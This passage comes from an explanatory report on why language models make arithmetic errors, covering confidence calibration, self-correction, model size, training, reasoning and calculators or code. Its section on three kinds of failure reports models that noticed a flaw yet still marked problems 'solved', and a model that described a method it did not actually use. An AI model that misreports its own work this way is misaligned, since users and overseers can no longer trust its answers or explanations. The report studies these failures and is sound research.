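| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 35.2% | 59.5 / 21.3 points | 0.67 / 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 52.6% | 45.1 / 6.5 points | 0.54 / 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM-Hard | 18.5% | 76.8 / 17.3 points | 0.54 / 0.82 |

If the models were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence equals their accuracy plus the calibration error. That sum is between 95% and 98% in all four rows, even though accuracy ranges from less than a fifth of the problems to three quarters. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models of this size, which gave the highest confidence in 87% to 97% of their replies.

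Reasoning models give more useful confidence figures. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) collected ten answers per question from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The table shows the average AUROC on three sets of mathematics problems. The last row uses the plain average of agreement and stated confidence.

| Signal | 1 answer | 2 answers | 5 answers | 8 answers |
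|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Agreement | – | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Both | – | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Two answers with both signals therefore worked better than eight answers with either signal alone, probably because two answers can only match or differ, so many questions tie on agreement and stated confidence can help separate them. The signals were weaker on GSM8K, the set closest to everyday calculations, where a single stated confidence scored 0.69 and both signals with two answers scored 0.78. Del and colleagues measured only how well the signals ranked answers, so the answers these models gave with 90% confidence could still be right much more or less than 90% of the time.

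Training can make a model's stated confidence better calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method and tests it on confidence averaged over repeated answers. The method lowered calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in training and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on others.

### Reading the token probabilities

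A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so one might expect a wrong digit to have a low one. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested this on five open models. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 82.4% | 35.0% |
| Calibration error, final answer only | 16.6 points | 62.2 points |
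| Calibration error, average over the whole solution | 5.3 points | 45.7 points |
| Calibration error, model judges its answer true or false | 9.7 points | 33.3 points |

The probabilities of the final answer's digits are the least useful place to look for signs of an error. On GSM-Hard they averaged about 97%, although two thirds of the answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B with reasoning got 81.0% of these problems right and had a calibration error of 19.0 points, so it gave its final digits a probability of practically 100% every time. This happens because a final answer usually follows from the working. In the deposit problem, once the model has written 1.0788453 for the power, $53,942.27 is the natural continuation, and the uncertainty, if any, was at the earlier digit.

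Averaging over the whole solution includes that earlier digit but dilutes it. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, 199 with a probability of 99% and one with 20%. The geometric mean,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀₀)^(1/200),

is 98.2%, compared with 99% if the doubtful token had been like the others. Wrong solutions did have slightly lower averages than right ones. But the 5.3 points on GSM8K are partly luck. The average probability was at or near 80% on both sets, which happens to be close to the accuracy on GSM8K and far above the accuracy on GSM-Hard.

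Ma and colleagues corrected much of the overconfidence by fitting a curve to problems with known answers. For the final digits on GSM-Hard, this reduced the calibration error from 62.2 to 6.4 points. The correction did not always work on other problems. Fitted on GSM-Hard and applied to GSM8K, it increased the calibration error by 18.9 points. Such a correction therefore needs to be fitted on solved problems about as difficult as the ones it will be used on.

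### Asking again

Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes an error only if the wrong answers differ. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers match. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B answered each problem eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off. On 500 competition problems, two wrong answers by the 8B model to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five tests, and in all nine comparisons limited to problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

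If a model gets a problem right one time in five, two attempts are both wrong 64% of the time. If two wrong answers match 51% of the time, the attempts agree on a wrong number in 33% of cases and on the right one in only 4%, so when they agree, the answer is usually wrong.

Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which a model got fewer than half of its eight answers right, from 36.9% to 13.6%. Agreement therefore remained a strong signal overall. On the competition problems, the 8B model's AUROC was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. A user who asks twice and gets the same number has good reason to trust it on a routine calculation, but much less reason on a hard one. This is consistent with the second ORCA run, in which the free chatbots repeated the same wrong number in roughly a third to a half of cases.

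### Cautious wording

Most users see only the text of an answer, without probabilities or a confidence figure. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) marked hedges such as "I think" and "might" in answers by five open models to 142 factual questions. Each question came in a complete version and in one that left out what it was about. Only 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1% of right ones, and hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). The study did not test calculations, and its prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

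When the question was incomplete, the models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they answered, and only 5.7% of those answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. This matters for calculations because many questions leave a convention open, such as whether savings are deposited at the start or end of the year, and a reader can check the assumption if the solution states it.

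In Qwen3-8B's long mathematical solutions, cautious words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" predicted wrong answers only because harder problems led to longer replies, which contain more words of every kind. Counting the cautious words separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, but the figure fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when Althoubi removed the effect of length. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found more tentative words per 100 words in wrong explanations, so length cannot fully explain the pattern in every setting, but the task there was to classify classroom talk.

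### Why models answer anyway

Early language models often failed in obvious ways. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, including addition, with 3,142 sums of numbers of up to 100 digits. They classified each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant (not answering the question).

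Larger models, and models with additional training to follow instructions, got more answers right. They also avoided far fewer questions, and plausible wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Avoidance did not rise reliably with difficulty, so a model was hardly more likely to decline a calculation it could not do than one it could.

This was less of a loss of caution than it may seem, because much of the early avoidance was text that did not answer the question, rather than a considered "I don't know". But it had a useful side effect, since a user who gets nonsense in reply to 20 + 183 does not rely on the model for sums. A model that adds 50-digit numbers correctly but fails on "Add 3913 and 92", an example from Zhou and colleagues, is harder to use safely.

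These models date from 2020 to 2023 and used neither long reasoning nor tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer systems, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they picked the examples by hand, so the collection doesn't show how often such failures occur. By late 2026, the strongest models decline most impossible engineering problems. Yang and Wang report that 275 of 279 rejections, excluding those by gpt-oss-120b, named the planted flaw. These rejections don't show that models signal doubt about their own arithmetic, though, and the two best commercial models in Mohsenvand's test gave a finished answer to every sum they got wrong.

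#### The argument from scoring

In OpenAI's paper on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined are scored this way. Developers who train and select models for high scores therefore favour models that guess.

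The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The instructions would name a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. An answer that is correct with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a deduction of 1 point, and one of 90% means 9 points. For 75% the paper states a deduction of 2, but its own formula gives 3. (This is a fair example of the kind of slip that fluent text hides, whoever wrote it.)

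The argument is a better explanation of why models seldom admit doubt than of why they miscalculate. A model doing a calculation can check its working instead of guessing or declining to answer, and scoring by final answers rewards checking too. The paper acknowledges that better models eliminate some of these errors. It gives the example of counting the letters in a word, where DeepSeek-V3 failed and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded.

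Sadi and colleagues predict that, if the argument is right, models will usually guess when a question is incomplete, and their wording will not reveal the guess. Both predictions held. The models answered two thirds of the incomplete questions, and their wrong answers to these contained hedges about as often as their wrong answers to complete questions (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be chance). But a model that failed to detect the missing information would behave the same way, so the result does not show that scoring is the cause.

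### What readers notice

Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers without a matching gain in accuracy. In mathematics, greater length may be a reason for less confidence. In Althoubi's data, longer output was one of the strongest signs of a wrong answer to competition problems, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.97 depending on the model and the test. That length includes reasoning text, which chatbots often hide, so it can differ from the length a reader sees.

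Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether model outputs were correct. The dangerous mistake, accepting a wrong output, was rare only for easy additions and for many of the anagrams, where checking takes a few seconds. People could tell which questions were hard but did not reject more of the answers to those questions.

Errors can be hard to locate even for readers with mathematical training. The annotators of ProcessBench had that training and knew they were looking for errors, yet they often disagreed about where a solution first went wrong. Someone who wants a loan balance usually is not looking for errors and is probably less likely to notice one.

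### Whether models find their own errors

If people miss errors, the model might find them itself. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters who made the mistake. In one condition, the user's message contained a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the same wrong answer stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The problems ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics, and Tsui defined the blind spot as

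1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

Across 14 open models without reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot on word problems was 97%, so it almost never recovered from an error planted in its own reply, although it could correct the same error in a user's message.

When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time, or 79.3% with "Wait" added. With reasoning switched on, it reached the right answer 89.4% of the time. The models evidently had the ability to correct the error but did not use it. Tsui added the word only after errors, however, so these figures do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

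The likely cause is the training text. The typical reply in ordinary collections of example replies contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", compared with 170 such words in one collection written by reasoning models. Further training of Llama-3.1-8B on only 5,306 replies from a similar collection reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even though almost none of those replies were about mathematics.

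Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, but they can still miss many errors. On solutions containing errors that models had actually made, a small DeepSeek-R1 model recovered 49% of the time. It counts as having almost no blind spot because it recovered as often from its own errors as from the user's.

Planted errors also make the problem look more like inattention than it is. Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, and it is unclear whether they could not find the rest or just did not. Asking a model to check its work can therefore recover some slips, but a model that miscalculated a power may well miscalculate it again.

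The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works when reliable feedback comes from outside the model. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that newer models, including DeepSeek-R1, do improve their answers over repeated rounds, though each round helps less than the last.

### Three different failures

At least three separate things can go wrong, and a reader can respond differently to each. People often describe them all as models being unaware of their mistakes or hiding them.

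The first is that the model does not notice the error. This is probably true of most arithmetic slips, and the solution then expresses no doubt. It also includes cases where the model runs a suitable check but misreads the result. Asking the model again, or presenting the solution as someone else's, sometimes helps it notice the error.

The second is that the model detects the flaw but does not report it in its final verdict. The clearest case is the engineering problems that models corrected and then marked "solved". It also happened on more ordinary problems. According to Yang and Wang, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject a flawed standard problem in 23 replies, but had stated the flaw in 11 of them. Because the flaw is stated in the text, a careful reader or a better answer format can recover it.

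The third failure is that the model describes a method it did not use, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of 36 + 59 and the mislabelled smoke-plume equations. The answer may still be right, so this failure is separate from the other two. Readers can detect it only by comparing the description with the working or, when the model shows no working, as with 36 + 59, by examining the model's internal computation.

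## The effect of model size, mathematical training and longer reasoning

Newer models calculate better than older ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 harder mechanics problems and GPT-5.6-Sol solved 22, and Gemini's score rose by about ten points between the two ORCA runs. But a new generation usually combines a larger model, different training and longer reasoning, so neither comparison shows which change led to the improvement.

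An older experiment comes closer to separating the causes. In *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained models of four sizes, all called MathGLM, only on arithmetic. Each model learned from 50 million expressions that combined additions, multiplications, powers and other operations. For the two larger sizes, the researchers trained one version on examples that simplify the expression step by step and another on examples that give only the result.

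| Parameters | Trained on results only | Trained on written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | – | 61.2% |
| 100 million | – | 70.3% |
| 500 million | 32.0% | 89.6% |
| 2 billion | 40.8% | 93.0% |

Making the model four times as large added 9 points without written steps and 3 points with them. Writing out the steps added more than 50 points at either size, and the smallest model with steps beat the largest one without. GPT-4, a far larger general model, got 18.8% of the same expressions right. On this test, the kind of training and the written steps mattered more than size. However, the test expressions came from the same generator as the training data, so the smaller models had been trained on the same kind of expressions they were tested on.

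Most of the wrong answers were close. The largest model tested without steps got 40.8% of its answers exactly right, but 94.3% were within 1% of the correct value. A test with a tolerance of 1% would have marked nine tenths of the model's wrong answers as correct.

### Size within one family

Ran and colleagues tested two pairs of models that differ mainly in size. A computer did the arithmetic, so the scores measure how well each model chose and applied formulas.

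| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5, 397 billion parameters | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen-3.5, 9 billion parameters | 63.4% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro (larger) | 82.6% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash (smaller) | 81.7% | 91.1% |

Size made a large difference for Qwen and hardly any for DeepSeek. Without reasoning, the two DeepSeek models scored less than a point apart, which is within the variation between runs. The larger one was more consistent, though, solving 75.5% of the problems in all three runs, compared with 69.5% for the smaller one.

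Part of Qwen's gap comes from trouble remembering formulas, since the small model's score fell far more than a strong model's when the question no longer supplied them. Size matters less when the models compared are from different generations. Qwen-2.5-72B, an older model, scored 41.1% without reasoning, 22 points below the newer Qwen model with an eighth of its parameters. Models of similar size can also differ widely in plain arithmetic, as Bolton and colleagues found when they tested small models on multiplication.

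Smaller models sometimes do better than larger ones. The MathGLM model with 100 million parameters got every five-digit addition right, while the 2-billion-parameter model got 99.4%. On mixed calculations with six-digit numbers, the 500-million model scored 79.6% and the 2-billion model 78.2%. Differences this small could be chance, but they show that extra size helps little once a task is easy for both models. On five-digit multiplication, which is much harder, accuracy rose from 41.6% for the smallest model to 59.6% for the 500-million model and 89.9% for the largest.

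### Training on mathematical text

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues at Google (2022) measured what mathematical text adds to a general model. They continued training three sizes of PaLM, Google's language model at the time, on scientific papers and web pages with formulas, and called the results Minerva. Each Minerva model is the same size as the PaLM model it came from, so the extra training explains the difference between them.

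| Parameters | School competition problems (MATH) | Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | University science problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% → 14.1% | 4.1% → 16.2% | 1.5% → 7.7% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% → 27.6% | 33.0% → 52.4% | 5.9% → 12.9% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% → 33.6% | 56.5% → 58.8% | 7.1% → 17.6% |

On the competition problems, the smallest Minerva model beat the largest PaLM model, which has more than 60 times as many parameters. On the word problems, the mathematical training raised the largest model's score by only 2.3 points. That model was trained on much less of the new text than the smallest, 26 billion tokens compared with 164 billion, so it might have gained more with further training. The word problems also need little specialised notation, and a model of that size may already have learned most of what they require.

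Lewkowycz and colleagues had the largest Minerva model attempt each word problem 40 times and kept its most common answer. This raised its accuracy from 58.8% to 78.5%, so it could evidently solve many problems that it got wrong on a single try.

The 62-billion-parameter model solved 201 of the 216 problems that only one of the two models got right, and the 8-billion-parameter model solved the other 15. Of the smaller model's 201 errors, 82 were faulty reasoning, 70 were wrong calculations and 16 were incorrect facts. Wrong calculations therefore accounted for about a third of the errors that the larger model avoided. This breakdown doesn't cover problems that neither model solved.

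Calculation errors make up a smaller share of the total in a newer count. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 230 logical errors, 185 misunderstandings of the problem, 61 numerical errors (about 12%) and 39 algebraic errors. The models and problems differ from Minerva's, so the two counts cannot establish a trend, but a decline would make sense if newer models calculate better and face harder problems.

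Mathematical training can also teach a model to set up a calculation without teaching it to carry the calculation out correctly. Yang and colleagues trained a general model with 10 billion parameters on about 200,000 Chinese primary-school word problems. When the training examples gave only the expression and its result, the model wrote a correct expression for 71.4% of the test problems but a correct answer for only 41.2%. When the examples worked through the expression in steps, it wrote slightly fewer correct expressions (69.1%) but many more correct answers (58.7%). The paper reports this improvement in answers as an absolute gain of 42.29%, but that is the relative gain, and the absolute gain is 17.4 percentage points.

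*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) argues that mathematical training and step-by-step prompts raise scores, but that they still depend on the model getting the intermediate arithmetic right.

#### Training on a subject

Knowledge of a subject does not make up for a weak model. On the atmospheric science problems, the climate-adapted ClimateGPT models scored 0.8% (13 billion parameters) and 3.1% (70 billion) when they had to write programs. They scored 3.7% and 4.1% when they answered in prose, so difficulty with programming explains only a little of the failure.

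Ran and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to weak base models, the general models that the developers started from. They did not test those base models, so they could not measure whether the climate training helped or hurt. Still, the newer Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored 63.4% without special climate training.

### Training on arithmetic itself

MathGLM was trained directly on arithmetic, but its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Yang and colleagues first trained it on numbers of up to five digits, then added 50,000 examples with numbers of 5 to 12 digits, a thousandth as many as in the original training set. On mixed calculations, the largest model scored 85.2% with five-digit numbers, 67.7% with eight-digit numbers and 41.1% with twelve-digit numbers.

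#### Telling the model where each digit stands

Such failures occur partly because a model can lose track of which digits belong in the same column. A transformer receives the position of each token as an extra vector, called a position embedding. Positions are usually counted from the start of the text, so the position of a units digit depends on how long the preceding number is. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) restarted the count at each number and wrote the digits in reverse, so that the units digit was always first, the tens digit second, and so on.

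A model trained only on 20-digit numbers would normally learn nothing about position 50. To avoid this, McLeish and colleagues started numbering the digits at a random value between 1 and 100 during training. The first digit of a number could then have position 1 in one example and position 50 in another, as long as digits in the same column had the same position.

Small models with these embeddings trained on sums of up to 20 digits and then added longer numbers, up to 100 digits, with 92.9% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.1% in a network that runs the same layers repeatedly. Training took one day on a single graphics processor. In multiplication, accuracy was near perfect only up to 15 digits, the range covered in training.

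These models did only arithmetic and sorting, and McLeish and colleagues did not test the embeddings on ordinary language. Ni adds that such changes often cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained. A company would have to adopt them before paying for training, to improve the model at a task that a calculator already does perfectly.

#### Why multiplication is hard to learn

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, also written with the digits reversed. It got about 81% of the individual digits right but only about 1% of the whole products. As in the older tests of multiplication, it got the digits at both ends right and most of those in the middle wrong.

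A small product, 12 × 34, shows what the middle digits require:

- Units: 2 × 4 = 8. Write 8.
- Tens: 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
- Hundreds: 1 × 3, plus the carried 1, makes 4. Write 4.

The result is 408. The values 8, 10 and 4 are running sums, and each is enough for the model to work out the current digit and the next carry. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, a middle column is the sum of up to four products and a carry that depends on all the columns before it. Bai and colleagues changed single digits of the input and found that the model's middle digits did not change as they should. The model had learned a partial solution and did not improve on it in 60 passes through the data.

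Two changes to the training solved this. In the first, Bai and colleagues began with examples that included the written steps, then deleted eight more tokens of those steps after every pass through the data until only the problem and the answer remained. The model then got 100% of the products right without writing any steps. In the second, they added a loss that trained the model to represent the running sum internally, and it got 99% right. Without either change, a twelve-layer network did no better than the two-layer one.

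Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training steers a transformer away from learning the necessary connections. Their experiment supports this for a data set of 80,800 examples. MathGLM was trained on about 600 times as many examples and had easier problems to start from. Its largest model got 94.9% of four-digit products right with ordinary training. More data therefore helps a great deal, although the model still makes errors.

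#### A different layout

Both remedies worked for numbers of one fixed length. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the difficulty of multiplication comes from writing the numbers in a single line and asking for the answer at once, not from the long chain of carries.

Wei used binary numbers and arranged the products of all pairs of digits in a grid. A network with 321 parameters updates each cell using only the cells next to it. The products move diagonally into the first column, where the network adds them and passes on the carries. The network learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. It then multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits (about 1,233 decimal digits) without an error in the test.

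This shows that a neural network can learn an exact rule from short examples and apply it to numbers hundreds of times longer. But the grid already contains every partial product in place, so the network only has to add. Transformers did not benefit from the layout. They learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on a larger grid.

### Rewarding the correct final number

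Developers train models to reason at length with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

In a common version, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem. A program compares each final number with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the text of an attempt more or less likely according to

reward − average reward of the group.

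Suppose a model tries the deposit problem eight times and reaches $53,892.27 twice. The average reward is 0.25, so the two correct attempts count +0.75 each and the six wrong ones −0.25 each. If the model recalculated the power only in the correct attempts, training makes it more likely to recalculate, without anyone having to write an example of a good check.

The method has its limits:

- If all eight attempts are wrong, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. An error that a model makes every time is therefore hard to train away.
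- The reward is only as strict as the program that checks the answer, so a wide tolerance also rewards small slips.
- An attempt that reaches the right number through a wrong step also earns full marks, and training makes the wrong step more likely.

Developers can reward each step of a calculation rather than the final answer alone. Ni cites two studies from 2022 and 2023 as evidence that this makes arithmetic considerably more reliable. Those studies predate the current reasoning models, so they don't show how much step rewards would help today.

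### Reasoning on and off

Ran and colleagues tested seven models on their 436 atmospheric science problems with long reasoning switched off, which leaves a model's size and training the same. A computer again did the arithmetic.

| Model | Off | On | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Increase in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.8% | 97.6% | 6.8 | 74% | – |
| Qwen-3.5-397B | 90.5% | 93.2% | 2.7 | 28% | 3.0 times |
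| Kimi K2.6 | 90.1% | 93.8% | 3.7 | 37% | 5.7 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 82.6% | 93.3% | 10.7 | 61% | 7.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 81.7% | 91.1% | 9.4 | 51% | 3.8 times |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 79.4% | 88.5% | 9.1 | 44% | 7.3 times |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 63.4% | 76.9% | 13.5 | 37% | 8.2 times |

(OpenAI returns only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so its length is not comparable.)

Ran and colleagues observe that the gains shrink as models get stronger. This is true in percentage points, but a model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10. The share of errors that reasoning removed does not follow this pattern. It was highest for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and lowest for Qwen-3.5-397B, which was almost as accurate as GPT-5.5 when both had reasoning off. For someone who relies on the answers, going from 9 wrong in 100 to 2 or 3 is a large improvement.

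Reasoning can make up for smaller size in some model families. DeepSeek's smaller model with reasoning beat the larger one without it by 8.5 points. The small Qwen-3.5 model with reasoning was still 13.6 points behind the large one without it, perhaps because reasoning cannot recover a formula the model never learned.

Ran and colleagues also had three of these models answer in prose, where they did the arithmetic themselves. Reasoning added 7.5 points for GPT-5.5, 7.1 for DeepSeek-V4-flash and 5.2 for Qwen-3.6-27B. Two of these three gains were smaller than in code, whereas all should be clearly larger if reasoning mainly prevented arithmetic slips. On textbook problems like these, longer reasoning seems to help mostly with choosing and applying the formula. Pure arithmetic is different. On the running totals, models without reasoning could handle only a few numbers at a time.

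#### A calculation that needs repetition

The extra text can give a model room to repeat a calculation, which one of the problems requires. The problem asks for the diameter of a particle with two electric charges that drifts through air as easily as a 100-nanometre particle with one charge. The formula for the diameter contains a correction for air resistance that itself depends on the diameter, so the solver has to guess a diameter, calculate the correction, use it to get a better diameter and repeat these steps until the value stops changing. The answer is 151.56 nanometres.

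In one set of prose answers, GPT-5.5 without reasoning wrote the correct formula but did not repeat the calculation, and gave 178.7. With reasoning, it gave 151.7. DeepSeek-V4-flash also used reasoning but stopped at 161.8. In other runs, most of the same models did repeat the calculation. Longer reasoning gives a model room to do this, but the model may still stop too early.

Reasoning can also run too long. In seven of its 1,308 attempts in prose, GPT-5.5 with reasoning reached the length limit before it gave an answer. The seven attempts involved only three problems.

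### Did more training solve multiplication?

In October 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) that language models would not learn to multiply reliably, however much data they saw. He was replying to someone who had cited MathGLM as proof that they could, and he said its results showed the opposite. MathGLM's accuracy fell steadily as the numbers got longer, whereas a pocket calculator would have scored 100% at every length. To Marcus, this decline meant that the model was generalising from similar examples and had not learned the procedure. He thought "some kind of hybrid" might work but that language models on their own would remain stuck.

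Yang and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. They wrote that, with enough training data, a model with 2 billion parameters can do multi-digit arithmetic with almost 100% accuracy. Their figures don't support this for long numbers. Marcus was right that the scores decline, but he misread them as scores for multiplication alone when they come from mixed calculations.

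The 2026 results contradict Marcus's prediction that language models would make no further progress. With long reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right in Mohsenvand's test, up to 20 digits by 20 digits. MathGLM had got more than half of its twelve-digit calculations wrong.

The claim about data has held up better. Developers improved the models of 2026 by training them to reason at length as well as by giving them more examples. Even leading commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still become less accurate as numbers grow if they have to answer immediately. Bai and colleagues found the same problem in a small network and removed it by changing the training objective. Training therefore closed most of the gap for multiplication, as Yang and colleagues expected, but it was a different kind of training from theirs.

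Marcus also asked for a complete and reliable grasp of the procedure, but the same models still failed on some sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Wei's grid and Mohsenvand's sketchpad come closest to exactness at any length. Both combine a small neural network with a fixed scheme that a person designed, the kind of hybrid Marcus had in mind. However, Wei's network learned the rule itself from examples.

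#### Advanced mathematics and a wrong sign

Research mathematics provides the strongest evidence of what training and reasoning can achieve. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026).

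The cause was a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript. Two others relied on a construction from that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to fixing an outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that it was unsurprising that one error had spread to three papers, and expected more errors to turn up.

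Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but it includes only problems found within a day, so it doesn't measure the error rate. The model could produce hundreds of results that mathematicians had failed to find and still get a sign wrong.

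## The effect of calculators and code

Longer reasoning makes a model's arithmetic more reliable, but a computer can do the same arithmetic almost instantly and without slips. To use one, the model has to write the calculation in a form that the surrounding software recognises. With the deposit problem, this works as follows:

1. The software puts a description of the tool into the model's input, together with the question.
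2. The model writes a call to the tool, such as `50000*(1+0.05/52)**78`.
3. The software pauses the model, and a computer evaluates the expression.
4. The software adds the result, 53892.27, to the text.
5. The model continues the text from there and writes the balance into its answer.

A calculator accepts one expression at a time, while code execution lets the model write a whole program with named values, conditions and repeated steps.

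The computer does only the third step, so errors can still enter at four points:

| Where | What goes wrong | In the deposit problem |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to call the tool | The model calculates in prose instead | Any arithmetic slip is possible |
| Translation into code | The code expresses a different calculation | `50000*(1+0.05*1.5)` gives $53,750 |
| Inputs and units | The formula is right, but a value in it is wrong | 72 weeks instead of 78 gives about $53,582 |
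| Copying the result | The model changes a digit in its final sentence | $53,892.27 becomes $53,829.27 |

A program can also fail to run. This is less dangerous, because the user gets an error message instead of a plausible but wrong number.

### Programs in place of written steps

Two research teams published this method in November 2022. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, a few sample questions, each followed by a short program. In one sample, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. The program gives each number a name, such as `bagel_cost`, and subtracts the total cost from $23. The samples contained no final answers, so Codex imitated them by writing a program, and the computer calculated the result. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method and included questions about financial documents.

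| Test | Steps in prose | Program |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems (Gao) | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-Hard, the same problems with larger numbers (Gao) | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| FinQA, financial questions (Chen) | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| ConvFinQA, financial questions in a conversation (Chen) | 45.6% | 64.6% |

Across all eight of their tests, Chen and colleagues found an average gain of about 12 points.

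GSM-Hard shows most clearly where the gain comes from, because it changes only one number in each question. Gao and colleagues compared 25 prose solutions with the solutions to the original questions. The steps were nearly identical in 16 cases, so the model could still choose the right steps but could no longer do the arithmetic. The program version also lost about 11 points on the larger numbers, even though a computer adds them just as easily. In some cases, the unusual numbers may have led Codex to write a different program, or the altered questions may have been faulty.

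Correcting the arithmetic afterwards helped much less. When Chen and colleagues used a calculator to fix the equations in prose solutions, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for programs. They explain that the calculator could process only some of the equations because it required a rigid format.

Accuracy also depended on how the model wrote the program. It fell to 60.2% when the variables were named just a, b and c, and to 45.8% when the model had to write the whole calculation as a single equation. A program therefore seems to help partly because, like a worked solution, it lets the model set up the calculation in steps.

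Other errors remained when code did the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues read 198 failures on another set of financial questions. In 47% the program had only a wrong input value, in 33% only the wrong logic, and in 15% both. They judged the answers in the remaining 5% to be correct.

### Long addition with code

Bie and colleagues also ran their long-addition test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, the only system whose accuracy did not drop substantially as the numbers grew to 100 digits. It usually wrote a short Python script, and Python adds whole numbers of any length exactly.

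The few remaining errors were missed calls and miscopied results, which came from the first and last of the four points in the table. A sum of two 100-digit numbers has at least 100 digits, and Gemini writes them one at a time. If it copied each digit with 99.99% accuracy, about one sum in a hundred would contain an error.

### Code against prose

Ran and colleagues ruled out both kinds of error in their atmospheric science test by requiring models to write a program and grading its output. Six configurations also answered the same 436 problems in prose.

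| Model | Code | Prose | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 97.6% | 95.6% | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning on | 91.1% | 90.2% | +0.9 |
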